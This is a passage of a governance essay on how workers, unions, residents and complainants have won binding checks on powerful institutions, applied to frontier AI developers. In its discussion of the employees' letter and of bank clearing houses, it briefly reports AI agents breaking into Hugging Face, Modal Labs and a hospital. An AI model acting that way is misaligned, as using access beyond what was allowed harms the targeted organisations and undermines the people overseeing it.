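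Google's staff used the same power for a different purpose in 2018. That March they learned that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition demanding that the company withdraw, and several resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it soon published AI principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. Unlike with Nimbus, Google could let the Maven contract lapse without breaking a promise.

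The victory did not give employees a say over the next contract. Google had written the principles itself, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge about weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Years later, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

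Unlike Maven, which was about how a customer would use AI, the employees' letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", was about the development of the models themselves. It appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) initially reported 1,134 signatories, all from companies building frontier models. There were soon more than 1,200, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

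The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask their employers to slow down, which was sensible given what a laboratory risks by slowing down alone. This also made the letter easy for managers to support, and Dario Amodei signed it. OpenAI responded that the world might one day need to pace AI, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work on how to do so, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

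When the boss signs a petition, employees risk less by signing it too, but the petition also puts less pressure on the boss. Nobody threatened to stop work, and no company had to do anything by a particular date. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei and Altman to support slower development in September. But the Hugging Face attack had already given them good reason to do so, and Altman was already talking publicly about pacing development.

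If the same 1,200 people had refused to work on the next large training run until outsiders had checked the safeguards, they would have had leverage. Refusing would have been risky. A company can replace a few objectors more easily than a few hundred, so each person's job depends on the others holding firm. Workers' leverage may also shrink as developers automate more of their own research.

### What Hollywood's writers put in a contract

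Unions solve part of this problem by bargaining for everyone at once and writing the result down. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, won its first contract terms on generative AI in September 2023 after a 148-day strike, according to Screen Daily.

Under these terms, no AI system counts as a writer. A studio cannot generate a script with a chatbot, hand it to a writer and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats the person as the first writer. According to the WGA's summary of the agreement, studios also may not require writers to use software such as ChatGPT, and must tell them if any material they receive contains AI-generated text. The two sides did not settle whether studios or developers may train AI on writers' scripts. The guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids such training.

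The contract has its own enforcement system. The Los Angeles Times's annotated copy (2023) refers to grievance and arbitration procedures in Articles 10 to 12. In a grievance, the union and the company first try to resolve the dispute themselves. If they fail, an arbitrator hears the claim and can issue a binding decision. A studio that breaks an AI clause therefore risks a binding ruling as well as bad publicity, and it cannot abolish the arbitrators on its own. According to the WGA, the 2026 contract added five arbitrators to the Los Angeles panel, replacing four who had left, and provided for five in New York.

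Enforcement still depends on somebody noticing the breach. A writer may not recognise a chatbot's work in a badly written outline, and the studio that should disclose it has a reason to hide it. In its guidance on AI, the guild asks members to report any AI they encounter at work. The same page lists the guild's court briefs, policy submissions and letters on AI up to November 2026, but no arbitration. The studios may be complying, or breaches may be going unnoticed or being settled quietly. Outsiders cannot tell how strong the clauses are until an arbitrator rules on them and the guild publishes the result.

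The writers bargained again, and in April 2026 more than 90% of those who voted approved a new contract that runs until May 2030 (WGA, 2026). It keeps the earlier AI terms and adds one that deals more directly with AI development. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers.

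The guild cannot veto such a licence, and the contract binds studios, not OpenAI or Anthropic. The new clause does not apply if a developer copies scripts without a licence. The writers have a lasting power to object to how their employers use AI, but a much weaker power over the use of scripts to train models, and scripts are only one part of the training data.

Employees of a frontier developer could try to bargain for something similar, such as an arbitrator to hear safety staff who object to a release. They would find this harder to win, because American labour law requires employers to negotiate with a union over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which products to make. A clause protecting an engineer who refuses to sign off a test is easier to classify as a working condition than a clause letting the union stop the release.

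### What residents can block

Companies need permission to build the enormous data centres that frontier models require. In February 2026 more than 300 people came to a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a room meant for 80, to oppose a data centre that had become public knowledge less than two weeks earlier. The council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the permitted uses of the site and restored the park originally planned for it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026).

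Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, publishes a widely quoted count of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* covers the first three months of that year, Fortune (2026) gives the total for 2025, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) continues the count to June. Heatmap Pro, a research service, counts only cancellations. Its figures appear in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a third count, by Relae.

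| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
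| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | At least 25 | Not given | Gizmodo |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion | Random Lengths News |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

The trackers agree that opposition has become much more effective, but their dollar estimates are uncertain. Heatmap Pro estimated that about $130 billion of projects were cancelled from July to September 2026, twice Relae's figure. Developers disclose the planned investment for only about 60% of projects. They also abandon most of these projects while still buying land and seeking permission, according to the Uptime Institute (2026), so they usually give up a plan rather than a building. Besides opposition from residents, shortages of power and grid equipment also delay projects, as Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*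 (2026) explains.

Residents owe much of this success to local government. A developer usually needs a council's approval, the council normally has to hold a public hearing, and councillors live among their voters. Campaigns also learn from each other. In Peculiar, Missouri, the developer of a $1.5 billion data centre had local officials sign non-disclosure agreements that kept them from telling residents the details. A woman from Chesterton, Indiana, who had helped defeat a similar project there, shared her campaign materials with residents of Peculiar. In October 2024 Peculiar's aldermen removed data centres from the town's permitted land uses.

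How long such a victory lasts depends on its form. In five of the sixteen cancellations Relae counted, the developer withdrew and can apply again. Seven were formal refusals, which settle the application but may not stop the next one. The other four resulted from zoning bans, which apply to every later developer until the council changes the rules, normally after another hearing. More than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or temporary halts, according to Jefferson Public Radio. New York's governor paused state permits for the largest data centres in July 2026 by executive order, which a governor can withdraw without consulting the residents who wanted it.

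Developers can fight a refusal. In Saline, Michigan, a local vote went against a $16 billion data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued the township, the township settled, and construction began weeks after the vote, Fortune reports. A small town may not be able to afford a long case against a company with billions at stake. In Pennsylvania, a developer whose project had been rejected offered households $10,000 each for their support, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*. A Pennsylvania congressman has introduced a bill to protect municipalities from federal lawsuits over such refusals.

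Some of the opposition comes from people who simply don't want to live next to a large building, and a developer can often satisfy them by building in another town. Their objections are still legitimate, because residents would bear the harms they worry about, such as higher electricity bills, water use and noise. But these harms come from the building rather than from the AI models it would run. Someone in New Brunswick can help keep a data centre out of the city, while staff at a hospital in another state who are worried about those models have no say in the decision.

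If enough towns refused data centres, developers would have less computing power and might have to train their models more slowly. That would limit careful and careless developers alike, and neither would learn from it what to fix. A council could not easily use its power more precisely, because planning law generally lets it attach only conditions on a building's effects on its surroundings, such as noise limits or payment for a new road. A council that approved a data centre only if outsiders could test the models inside would probably exceed its powers.

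## When has a concession become a binding right in other fields?

Google's staff won a pledge on AI weapons in 2018, and the company removed it less than seven years later. Most concessions by AI developers are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last. Concessions in anti-poverty programmes, development lending, factory safety and pollution control have a longer history. They include some that people learned to defend, and a few that those in power can no longer withdraw on their own.

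### Officials who wanted outside pressure

Officials sometimes make concessions to gain allies, rather than because they are losing. Fox, Robinson and Hossain (2023), in *Pathways towards power shifts*, studied cases in which officials helped poor or marginalised people to organise because the officials wanted support against opponents inside their own government. The researchers call this an "opening from above". Promises alone did not count. Officials had to do something that made it safer or easier for people to act together, such as funding a peasant association or giving citizens' groups the right to monitor textbook deliveries.

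The team considered about 75 candidates and kept 19 cases from twelve countries in Latin America, Asia and Africa, with no more than two per country. They used process tracing to reconstruct the events in each case step by step and see what led to what. They then applied qualitative comparative analysis, a method for samples too small for ordinary statistics. Researchers mark each condition as present or absent in each case, then use logic to find the combinations that go with an outcome. The outcome here was a "power shift", meaning that under-represented people gained some leverage through the opening and kept it for at least several years, even if they lost it later.

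The paper's abstract says half the openings led to power shifts, but its results list 12 of the 19. The conditions were distributed as follows:

| Condition | Cases with a power shift (12) | Cases without (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reformers in the bureaucracy | 12 | 4 |
| A political transition | 9 | 4 |
| An intensive opening | 12 | 0 |
| Intensive collective action | 10 | 0 |
| Intensive obstruction | 5 | 7 |

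An opening counted as intensive if it reached many people and gave them something substantial, such as large resources, a major legal change or real oversight of a programme. Every intensive opening led to a power shift, and no weaker one did. In *From Evidence to Action* (Fox, 2025), a talk about the findings, the lead researcher warned aid agencies not to rely on a few consultations to shift power.

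This perfect match calls for some caution because the same researchers judged both how intensive each opening was and whether power had shifted, and the two judgements overlap. For example, real oversight by citizens could make an opening intensive, and an oversight body that survived could count as a power shift. Still, five of the intensive openings succeeded despite serious obstruction, so those five were not just easy reforms.

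Protest was a clear immediate trigger in only three of the 19 cases. But Fox and colleagues selected cases because an opening from above had occurred, so we cannot tell from their sample how often people win power without one. They accept that protest drives most of the power shifts that consolidate rights, and they describe real openings from above as rare.

Passing a law did not guarantee a shift in power either. Bangladesh passed a law recognising women's right to protection from domestic violence, but the government never fully implemented it and few women brought cases under it.

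All 19 cases concern governments, which, unlike companies, can turn an opening into law. A developer's head of safety might want outside evaluators as allies against colleagues who are in a hurry to release a model, much as a reforming official might want a peasant association. But the head of safety can offer evaluators access only while the chief executive allows it.

### Mexico's village food stores

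The study grew out of a case in Mexico that conventional theories could not explain. In 1979 the country's authoritarian government began opening thousands of village food stores for the rural poor. Officials also set up about 300 regional councils of community representatives, who met in the warehouses and monitored deliveries to the stores. Some officials mainly wanted the councils to stop theft and keep local bosses from taking over the supplies. Others hoped to encourage people to take part in development more widely. No organised movement had demanded the councils, and the regime had never before allowed people to organise freely across a region.

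About a third of the councils became independent. Members occupied warehouses when officials ignored their complaints about poor service. Much of the food agency's staff resented this independence, and the agency purged field workers who had encouraged participation. In some other regions, officials or local elites controlled the councils.

Just over a decade after the programme began, the Finance Ministry proposed abolishing it. By then the councils had enough allies in Congress to block the plan. Three decades after the launch, the stores still delivered food and a third of the councils remained independent, although their original allies in government had gone.

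Officials had granted the councils, but members used them to build organisations and alliances that the government could not end by cancelling a budget. The members do not seem to have gained a right that a court would enforce, and they might have had nowhere to appeal if Congress had sided with the Finance Ministry. Fox (2015), in *Social Accountability*, notes that the programme "failed" in two-thirds of the regions but certainly worked for the millions of people whom the independent councils represented.

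The purge of field workers may have a parallel at OpenAI. If Korbak and Balesni are right about why the company dismissed them, it too removed insiders who were helping outsiders find problems.

### Why information alone rarely changes conduct

Mexico's independent councils could act on what they learned in the warehouses, whereas many transparency projects give people information and leave them to find a use for it. Fox's 2015 review drew mainly on 25 quantitative evaluations of attempts to improve public services through citizen scrutiny.

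In an experiment in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, researchers and an education charity held village meetings to tell parents how much their children were learning and how they could take part in running the schools. Parents were officially supposed to do this through village education committees, but 92% of villagers did not know the committees existed, and a quarter of the parent members denied belonging to one. The meetings did not increase parents' involvement in the public schools. Fox points out that the committees were not independent, since the head teacher and the elected village head sat on them and local officials chose the parents.

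Another Indian experiment had a much better result. Officials ignored most poor people who applied for food ration cards, but those who also used the Right to Information Act to ask about their application's status and the usual wait consistently got their cards. Only bribery was as effective. Officials could not safely ignore these requests because the Act allows fines for failing to reply, and the researchers suspected that officials also worried about promotion.

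A study of village road-building in Indonesia supports a similar conclusion, although it is often cited as proof that audits work and community monitoring does not. The prospect of a government audit reduced the share of funds that went missing from 24% to 16%. But audits rarely led to official penalties, and officials mainly feared how their neighbours would react when the auditors' findings were read aloud in the village.

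Fox calls citizens' demands "voice" and the state's capacity to respond "teeth". Projects that only gave local people information had mixed results, while those that combined voice with teeth were more promising. He does not claim to have proved this, and the distinction needs testing on new studies because he developed it while reinterpreting finished ones.

Even a good procedure can be dangerous to use. Indian media have reported the murders of at least 50 people who had requested information under the Act.

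A developer's system card is more like the meetings in Uttar Pradesh than the ration-card requests, because reading it does not start a procedure that the developer has to complete.

### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

The World Bank has had such a procedure since the 1990s, largely because of a dam. Grant and Keohane used the Bank to show how an institution can answer to its funders but not to the poor.

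In the 1980s the World Bank lent India money for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada River. According to the Centre for Financial Accountability, the Narmada Bachao Andolan, a movement of people from the valley and their supporters, demanded a comprehensive review of the project. Campaigners abroad joined in, and on 21 September 1992 they published full-page advertisements against the dam in the *Financial Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*.

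That year an independent review accused the Bank of "gross delinquency" in applying its social and environmental policies. It also found that hundreds of thousands of people stood to lose their livelihoods, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Citizen complaint mechanisms in the World Bank Group* (2003). Members of Congress, which had to approve US contributions to the Bank, pressed for a complaints body. "There was no way to avoid the Inspection Panel," the Bank's Dutch executive director said later, in an Inspection Panel anniversary history (2018).

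The Bank's board created the Panel by resolution on 22 September 1993. By then India had given up the rest of the loan, and it eventually finished the dam with other money. The people of the Narmada valley had helped win a complaints procedure that others could use, but they did not save their own land.

People can complain to the Panel if they believe a project the Bank funds has harmed them or is likely to, and the government that borrowed the money cannot stop them. After that, they depend heavily on the Bank's board. According to the Inspection Panel's *Mandate and Procedures*, the Panel can only recommend an investigation, and the board decides whether to approve it. If the board approves, complainants can choose dispute resolution instead. An investigation establishes whether the Bank followed its own policies, and the board decides what to do about the findings. The Panel cannot stop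 a project or order the Bank to compensate anyone.

The board also appoints the Panel's three members, each for a single five-year term. This protects them from the Bank's managers but leaves them answerable to the board. They cannot open an investigation without a complaint, and people who fear reprisals may never file one. Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* (2026) calls this restriction a significant gap.

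Even so, the Panel's findings can have serious consequences. In Uganda, residents complained about a road project on which construction workers had sexually abused girls. The Bank accepted nearly all the allegations, drew up a plan to repair the harm, and suspended lending to the country until it carried out reforms, according to the Bank Information Center (2026), a group that helps communities hold development banks to account. The Bank chose to take these steps, but the complaint had made it much harder to do nothing.

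Campaigners have kept pressing for stronger powers. Devex's *Fears grow World Bank board could compromise on accountability reforms* reports that they and former Panel members asked for monitoring of the Bank's action plans, independent dispute resolution, and the right to complain for up to two years after a project ended. In 2020 the board created a dispute resolution service, allowed the Panel to verify some action plans, and extended the deadline for complaints to fifteen months after a loan closed.

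In June 2026 the board changed the system again, approving a merger of the Panel, the dispute resolution service and the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the World Bank Group's private-sector projects (World Bank, 2026). Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) reported that the detailed policy was still to come. According to Accountability Counsel's *45 civil society organizations call on the World Bank Group* (2026), the board promised "non-regression", and 45 civil society groups asked for an open process to choose the new body's head.

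Campaigners disagreed about the merger, though both sides seem to have described the existing system fairly. In Urgewald's *The demise of Accountability at the WBG* (2026), opponents defended bodies that for over thirty years had documented harm and forced the Bank to respond. Bank Information Center's *World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system* (2026) supported the merger because the existing system "routinely fails to deliver remedy".

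The people most likely to need the new body have no vote on its powers. The board would find it embarrassing to abolish a procedure that at least seventeen other institutions have copied, but it could still weaken the procedure by resolution. After more than thirty years, people have a well-established right to complain, but whether they get a remedy still depends on the Bank.

### The Bangladesh factory-safety Accord

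Garment workers' unions obtained a firmer commitment from clothing brands, but only after a disaster. On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered workers back inside. Auditors working for Western buyers had inspected factories in the building without warning that it was unsafe.

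Unions and labour groups had drafted a factory safety agreement before the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013. PVH, the American owner of Tommy Hilfiger, signed it in March 2012, while ABC News was preparing a report on a deadly fire at one of PVH's suppliers. The agreement needed four companies to take effect, but the German retailer Tchibo was the only other one to sign. Within weeks of the collapse, dozens of brands had signed a new version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

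The Accord was a five-year contract between the brands and the unions. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and had to stop buying from factories that refused to carry them out. A committee with equal numbers of company and union representatives ran the programme, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. If the committee did not settle a dispute, either side could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court to enforce the decision.

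In 2016 the unions used this power against two brands, whose names remained confidential. They argued that the brands had not done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. The brands could not have ended the cases by closing a complaints office. After the arbitrators ruled that they could hear the cases, both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

Many factories missed their repair deadlines, but by 2021 they had fixed more than 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. It is hard to know how much the binding contract contributed. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies had set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power to take brands to arbitration. It also reported completing more than 90% of repairs by the time it closed in 2018. Both programmes could cut off a factory's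 orders, and both faced intense publicity after Rana Plaza. The Accord's clearest advantage was that workers' representatives could act if a brand lost interest.

The Accord had an end date, so the unions had to win it again. The parties extended it in 2018 and replaced it with an international agreement in 2021. Meanwhile, Bangladeshi factory owners and the government wanted the foreign-run inspectors to leave, and a court case could have forced them out. In 2020 the Accord handed its inspections to a local council, where unions and brands had to share control with the owners of the factories being inspected. The unions could still take brands to arbitration.

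Such a contract binds only the companies that sign it. The brands signed after a disaster that their customers could see, and the unions had a draft ready. People harmed by a frontier model may come from many countries and have no union to negotiate for them.

### Citizen suits against polluters

American environmental law lets outsiders take legal action without the polluter's consent. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, a private person can sue a company that violates the act's emission limits, or sue the government's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to perform a duty the law requires. Congress included similar provisions for these "citizen suits" in the Clean Water Act of 1972 and most other major environmental laws.

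Legislators granted these rights under strong public pressure. Some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, a year after a huge oil spill off Santa Barbara, California. Many in Congress also doubted that government agencies would enforce the new laws vigorously. Congress had to override President Nixon's veto to enact the Clean Water Act.

A claimant must normally give the polluter and the authorities 60 days' notice before suing. This gives the company time to comply and lets the government bring its own case, which blocks the citizen suit if the government pursues it diligently. A claimant who wins can get a court order to stop the pollution. Any civil penalties generally go to the Treasury rather than the claimant, but the court can make the polluter pay the claimant's legal costs.

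The Clean Water Act also makes breaches unusually easy to prove. A factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, usually with numerical limits, and must file public reports on what it discharges. Residents can therefore use the company's own figures as evidence against it. When the EPA cut back its enforcement in the early 1980s, environmental groups used these reports to bring many cases themselves.

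A dispute in South Carolina shows why the right to sue should not depend too much on officials. In 1992 environmental groups gave notice that they would sue Laidlaw, a company whose waste incinerator was discharging too much mercury into a river. Laidlaw persuaded the state to sue it first, drafted the state's complaint, and paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the groups could go to court. A federal judge ruled that this was not diligent enforcement and allowed the citizen suit. He later found that Laidlaw had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times and imposed a penalty of $405,800. In 2000 the Supreme Court agreed that the groups had standing, because some of their members had stopped using the river for fear of pollution.

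Judges have also narrowed the right. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that citizens could not use the Clean Water Act to sue over violations that were entirely in the past. Congress responded in part in 1990 by allowing Clean Air Act suits over repeated past violations. In 1992 the Court held that claimants need a concrete injury even under a law that lets "any person" sue.

Citizen suits have nevertheless survived for more than fifty years, including under presidents who disliked environmental regulation. Neither a polluter nor an EPA administrator can abolish them. Their weakness is that they enforce only existing standards. A resident who sues a factory that complied with a lax permit will lose, and someone suing an AI developer for breaching its own vague safety framework could have the same problem.

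### Do rules begin with one volunteer?

In an October 2026 preprint, Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a more encouraging history for companies willing to act alone. They list fifty older mechanisms for checking power, from football referees to bank capital rules, and say that almost every one began as a single rule adopted by one party that did not wait for the others. They therefore ask developers to begin by publishing who can stop a dangerous decision, with a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested.

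The list does not really establish this pattern. It shows which of the paper's questions each mechanism illustrates, but not who started it or why. The researchers call the examples "purely illustrative" and chose them to show principles of good governance, so a different list might contain many more rules that began with a treaty, a strike or a revolution.

Some of the fifty examples do not fit the claim well. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, which neither could have arranged alone. Another example is the veto of Rome's tribunes, officials who protected the common people, or plebeians. The Roman historian Livy, whom the paper cites, describes how the plebeians walked out of the city and came back only after the ruling class agreed to give them tribunes. The veto may have been a single rule, but the ruling class hardly offered it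 voluntarily.

Banking supervision is Rosenbacke and colleagues' main example of voluntary rules that later became law. They conclude that it began as an agreement among the banks being supervised. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's leading banks belonged to a clearing house, where they settled payments with each other. The clearing house examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled banks that failed.

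Voluntary and public supervision of banks in fact developed side by side. New York passed a law in 1829 that sent state commissioners to examine banks, more than twenty years before the clearing house opened in 1853. Federal bank examiners followed in the 1860s. Crises did much to strengthen public supervision. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, for example, after the panic of 1907.

The clearing house also had advantages that AI developers lack. The failure of one bank could start a run on the others, so members had a selfish reason to check each other. Expulsion was a serious punishment because a bank needed the clearing house to do business. A developer may be embarrassed when a rival's agent breaks into a hospital, but it usually loses no money, and there is no comparable body that could expel the rival.

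Pressure could still have mattered even if Rosenbacke and colleagues were right about how most mechanisms began. "One rule, adopted by one party" describes how many acted first, but it doesn't explain why they acted or what made the rule last. The World Bank's board acted alone when it created the Inspection Panel, but it did so after years of campaigning. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that voluntary arrangements are least binding when they matter most, and want contracts and then laws to follow.

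PVH's signature in 2012 is a good test of what a first mover can achieve. It gave the unions a text that a large brand had already accepted, which probably helped them move quickly after Rana Plaza. But for more than a year only one other company signed and the agreement protected nobody.

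## Which design features make oversight contestable?

Brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord had to obey an arbitrator, whereas the World Bank's board decides for itself what to do about the Inspection Panel's findings. Both arrangements were design choices, and anyone who drafts a law or contract for frontier developers will have to make similar ones. Most advice on these choices comes from research on democracy and on appeals against automated decisions, so it needs some adapting for companies that train models.

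### What challengers need

Developers often say that they serve the public interest, and some have consulted the public about what that means. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) think that consultation is not enough, because the company running it can keep awkward questions off the agenda, and an apparent consensus may hide the views of people who were not included. Outsiders therefore also need a way to object to the company's decisions. Cohen and Suzor think this requires an ability to organise, a separation of powers and independent information.

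Organising matters because most appeal procedures at technology companies let one person contest one decision. Groups usually get a hearing through a personal contact or a public scandal, and companies listen more to groups that represent a lot of revenue. A developer that took this condition seriously would give groups a formal route they could use without an invitation, both while the company was writing its safety rules and after it had broken them. The recommendations on government AI in Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* start even earlier, with the decision whether to automate.

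It also helps if people have several ways to challenge a decision. Australia's "robodebt" scheme used an automated calculation to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Exposing it took complaints to the department, a whistleblower, press coverage, a social media campaign, class actions, an ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission.

When a company separates powers internally, someone other than the people who want to release a model also judges whether it is ready. Cohen and Suzor borrow an idea from the criminologist John Braithwaite, who favours many "semi-autonomous" powers, each independent enough to do its job but still checked by others. In one of his examples, a production manager at a drug company who wants to overrule a quality control manager's adverse finding needs the chief executive to sign off. The chief executive might still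 side with the production manager, but could not later claim to have been unaware of the problem. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for objections from its safety team.

People who perform such checks need secure positions. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed hands. Many members of the AI ethics board at Axon, the maker of Tasers, resigned after the company failed to consult them about plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Cohen and Suzor suggest creating some of these posts by statute, as the EU has done with data protection officers, or letting an independent committee make the appointments.

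Critics need independent information because a developer that is the only source of facts about its models also decides what they can argue about. This can happen even when a company publishes a great deal. Several online platforms, for example, keep public archives of political advertisements, and there is evidence that the contents of these archives have influenced which election stories journalists cover. Cohen and Suzor recommend three additional sources: auditors who sell the developer no other services, a public database where anyone can report an incident, and a right to request documents, similar to freedom of information laws. A developer could refuse a request but would have to give a reason, which the applicant could dispute.

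### Writing the right down

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that people should have an individual right to contest important decisions AI makes about them, in addition to any regulation of the system as a whole.

Rights to contest differ in how much the law settles in advance. A "contestation rule" sets details such as who must receive notice, how long people have to complain and how soon they must get a response. A "contestation standard" establishes only a right to contest and leaves the details to later decision-makers. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) notes, these decision-makers may be private as well as public, so a company may end up designing the procedure for complaints against itself.

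Laws that let people contest decisions also differ in whether they provide only a procedure or grounds for winning as well. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but says little about how to do so or what would make a decision wrong. America's Fair Credit Billing Act, which Kaminski and Urban also examine, specifies both. It lists the kinds of billing error that a cardholder can dispute. The cardholder has 60 days to write to the card company, which must acknowledge the letter within 30 days. Within two billing cycles, and 90 days at most, the company must correct the bill or explain in writing why it believes the bill is right. Until then it may not try to collect the disputed amount.

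A law saying only that "affected groups may contest the release of a frontier model" would be much weaker than one with precise rules, such as a requirement that risk reports disclose every failed safety test. Under the vaguer law, a group could follow every step of a procedure written by the developer's lawyers, only to find that the developer had broken no rule. Precise rules can become outdated, which is a good reason to let a public body revise the technical ones, but the rules on deadlines and standing don't need to change whenever a new model comes out.

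Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, look at the same problem from the complainant's side. They divide the search for redress into four steps, and people can get stuck at any of them:

- **Realising that something is wrong.** Pittsburgh began using an algorithm to predict crime in February 2017, and the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a research paper. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that rejected more than 200 qualified job applicants because of their age, but each applicant saw only one rejection.
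- **Finding the right body.** A complainant may have to choose between the company, several regulators and a court. Pi and Proctor support the idea of an AI ombudsman, who could resolve some disputes cheaply and direct people elsewhere for the rest.
- **Getting evidence.** Teachers in Houston could not check the scores that an algorithm gave them, because the company that made it treated the method as a trade secret.
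- **Responding to the decision.** The complainant may win a remedy that does not repair the harm, or lose and need somewhere to appeal.

Pi and Proctor, following the writer Sara Ahmed, point out that complaint procedures can also delay or deflect complaints. In 2019, users of Apple's credit card alleged that it gave women lower credit limits than men with similar finances. One wrote that no appeal had worked. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. A proper appeal could have given customers this answer much earlier, which would also have benefited the companies behind the card.

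### A test for claims about control

A procedure can look good on paper without ever having stopped anything. The four disclosures that Rosenbacke and colleagues want from developers are a test for this. A developer that says someone can stop its dangerous decisions should publish:

- the name of the person who owns the decision, not just a committee or a job title;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
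- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions people challenged;
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested while independent observers watched, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was necessary. The number of stops is ambiguous, because frequent stops may mean that the supervisor is vigilant or that the company's earlier work is careless.

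A test of the power to order a halt is the hardest part of oversight to fake. For example, a supervisor could order a halt to a minor training run without warning while an observer timed how long the engineers took to comply. Powers that nobody uses can fail when people need them. The Swiss financial regulator had been worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers over the bank, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

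OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair and the date it received its current powers are public. To pass the test, OpenAI would also have to name the person responsible for each release decision, publish how many decisions the committee has changed, and either show that a halt works or admit that nobody has tried one.

A developer could pass the test without being contestable. For example, its named vice-president could have a well-rehearsed power to stop any release but listen only to employees. The test shows whether someone can stop a release, but a hospital also needs to know whether it can get that person to act. Three of the four team members disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may gain if developers adopt the team's ideas.

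Naming individuals also has a drawback. Surgeons who fear for their published death rates may refuse the sickest patients, and an engineer who expects blame may make whichever decision is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce this danger by judging people on how they made a decision, including whether they answered warnings in writing, rather than on how it turned out.

### Nine features and the failures they prevent

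These writers' work suggests nine design features for challenging a frontier developer, though none of them offers a complete design. Each feature removes a different reason a justified complaint might fail.

Affected people need **standing** to bring a complaint themselves. Otherwise, it depends on whether an official takes an interest. Organisations that represent them need standing too, since few hospital patients will read a developer's risk report. Kaminski and Malgieri's group right to contest AI would meet this need. Being at serious risk should be enough for standing, because people who must wait until they are injured cannot prevent the injury. Cohen and Suzor would admit groups by objective criteria, which might include how many affected people they represent, so that a developer could not invite only groups that favour it.

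A **right to the relevant records** lets challengers seek evidence to prove their doubts. The most useful record is the one the developer makes before it acts. Rosenbacke and colleagues want it to show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. If staff add the objections afterwards, the record may wrongly suggest that the company considered them before it acted. The developer could keep some contents confidential, but not the record's existence, and it would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld.

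Even with records, a challenger will know less than the developer. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator of an AI system should have to show that a contested decision was fair. For a frontier model, suspicion alone should not be enough to put that burden on the developer. The challenger should first have to find a real gap in the evidence, which the developer is much better placed to fill.

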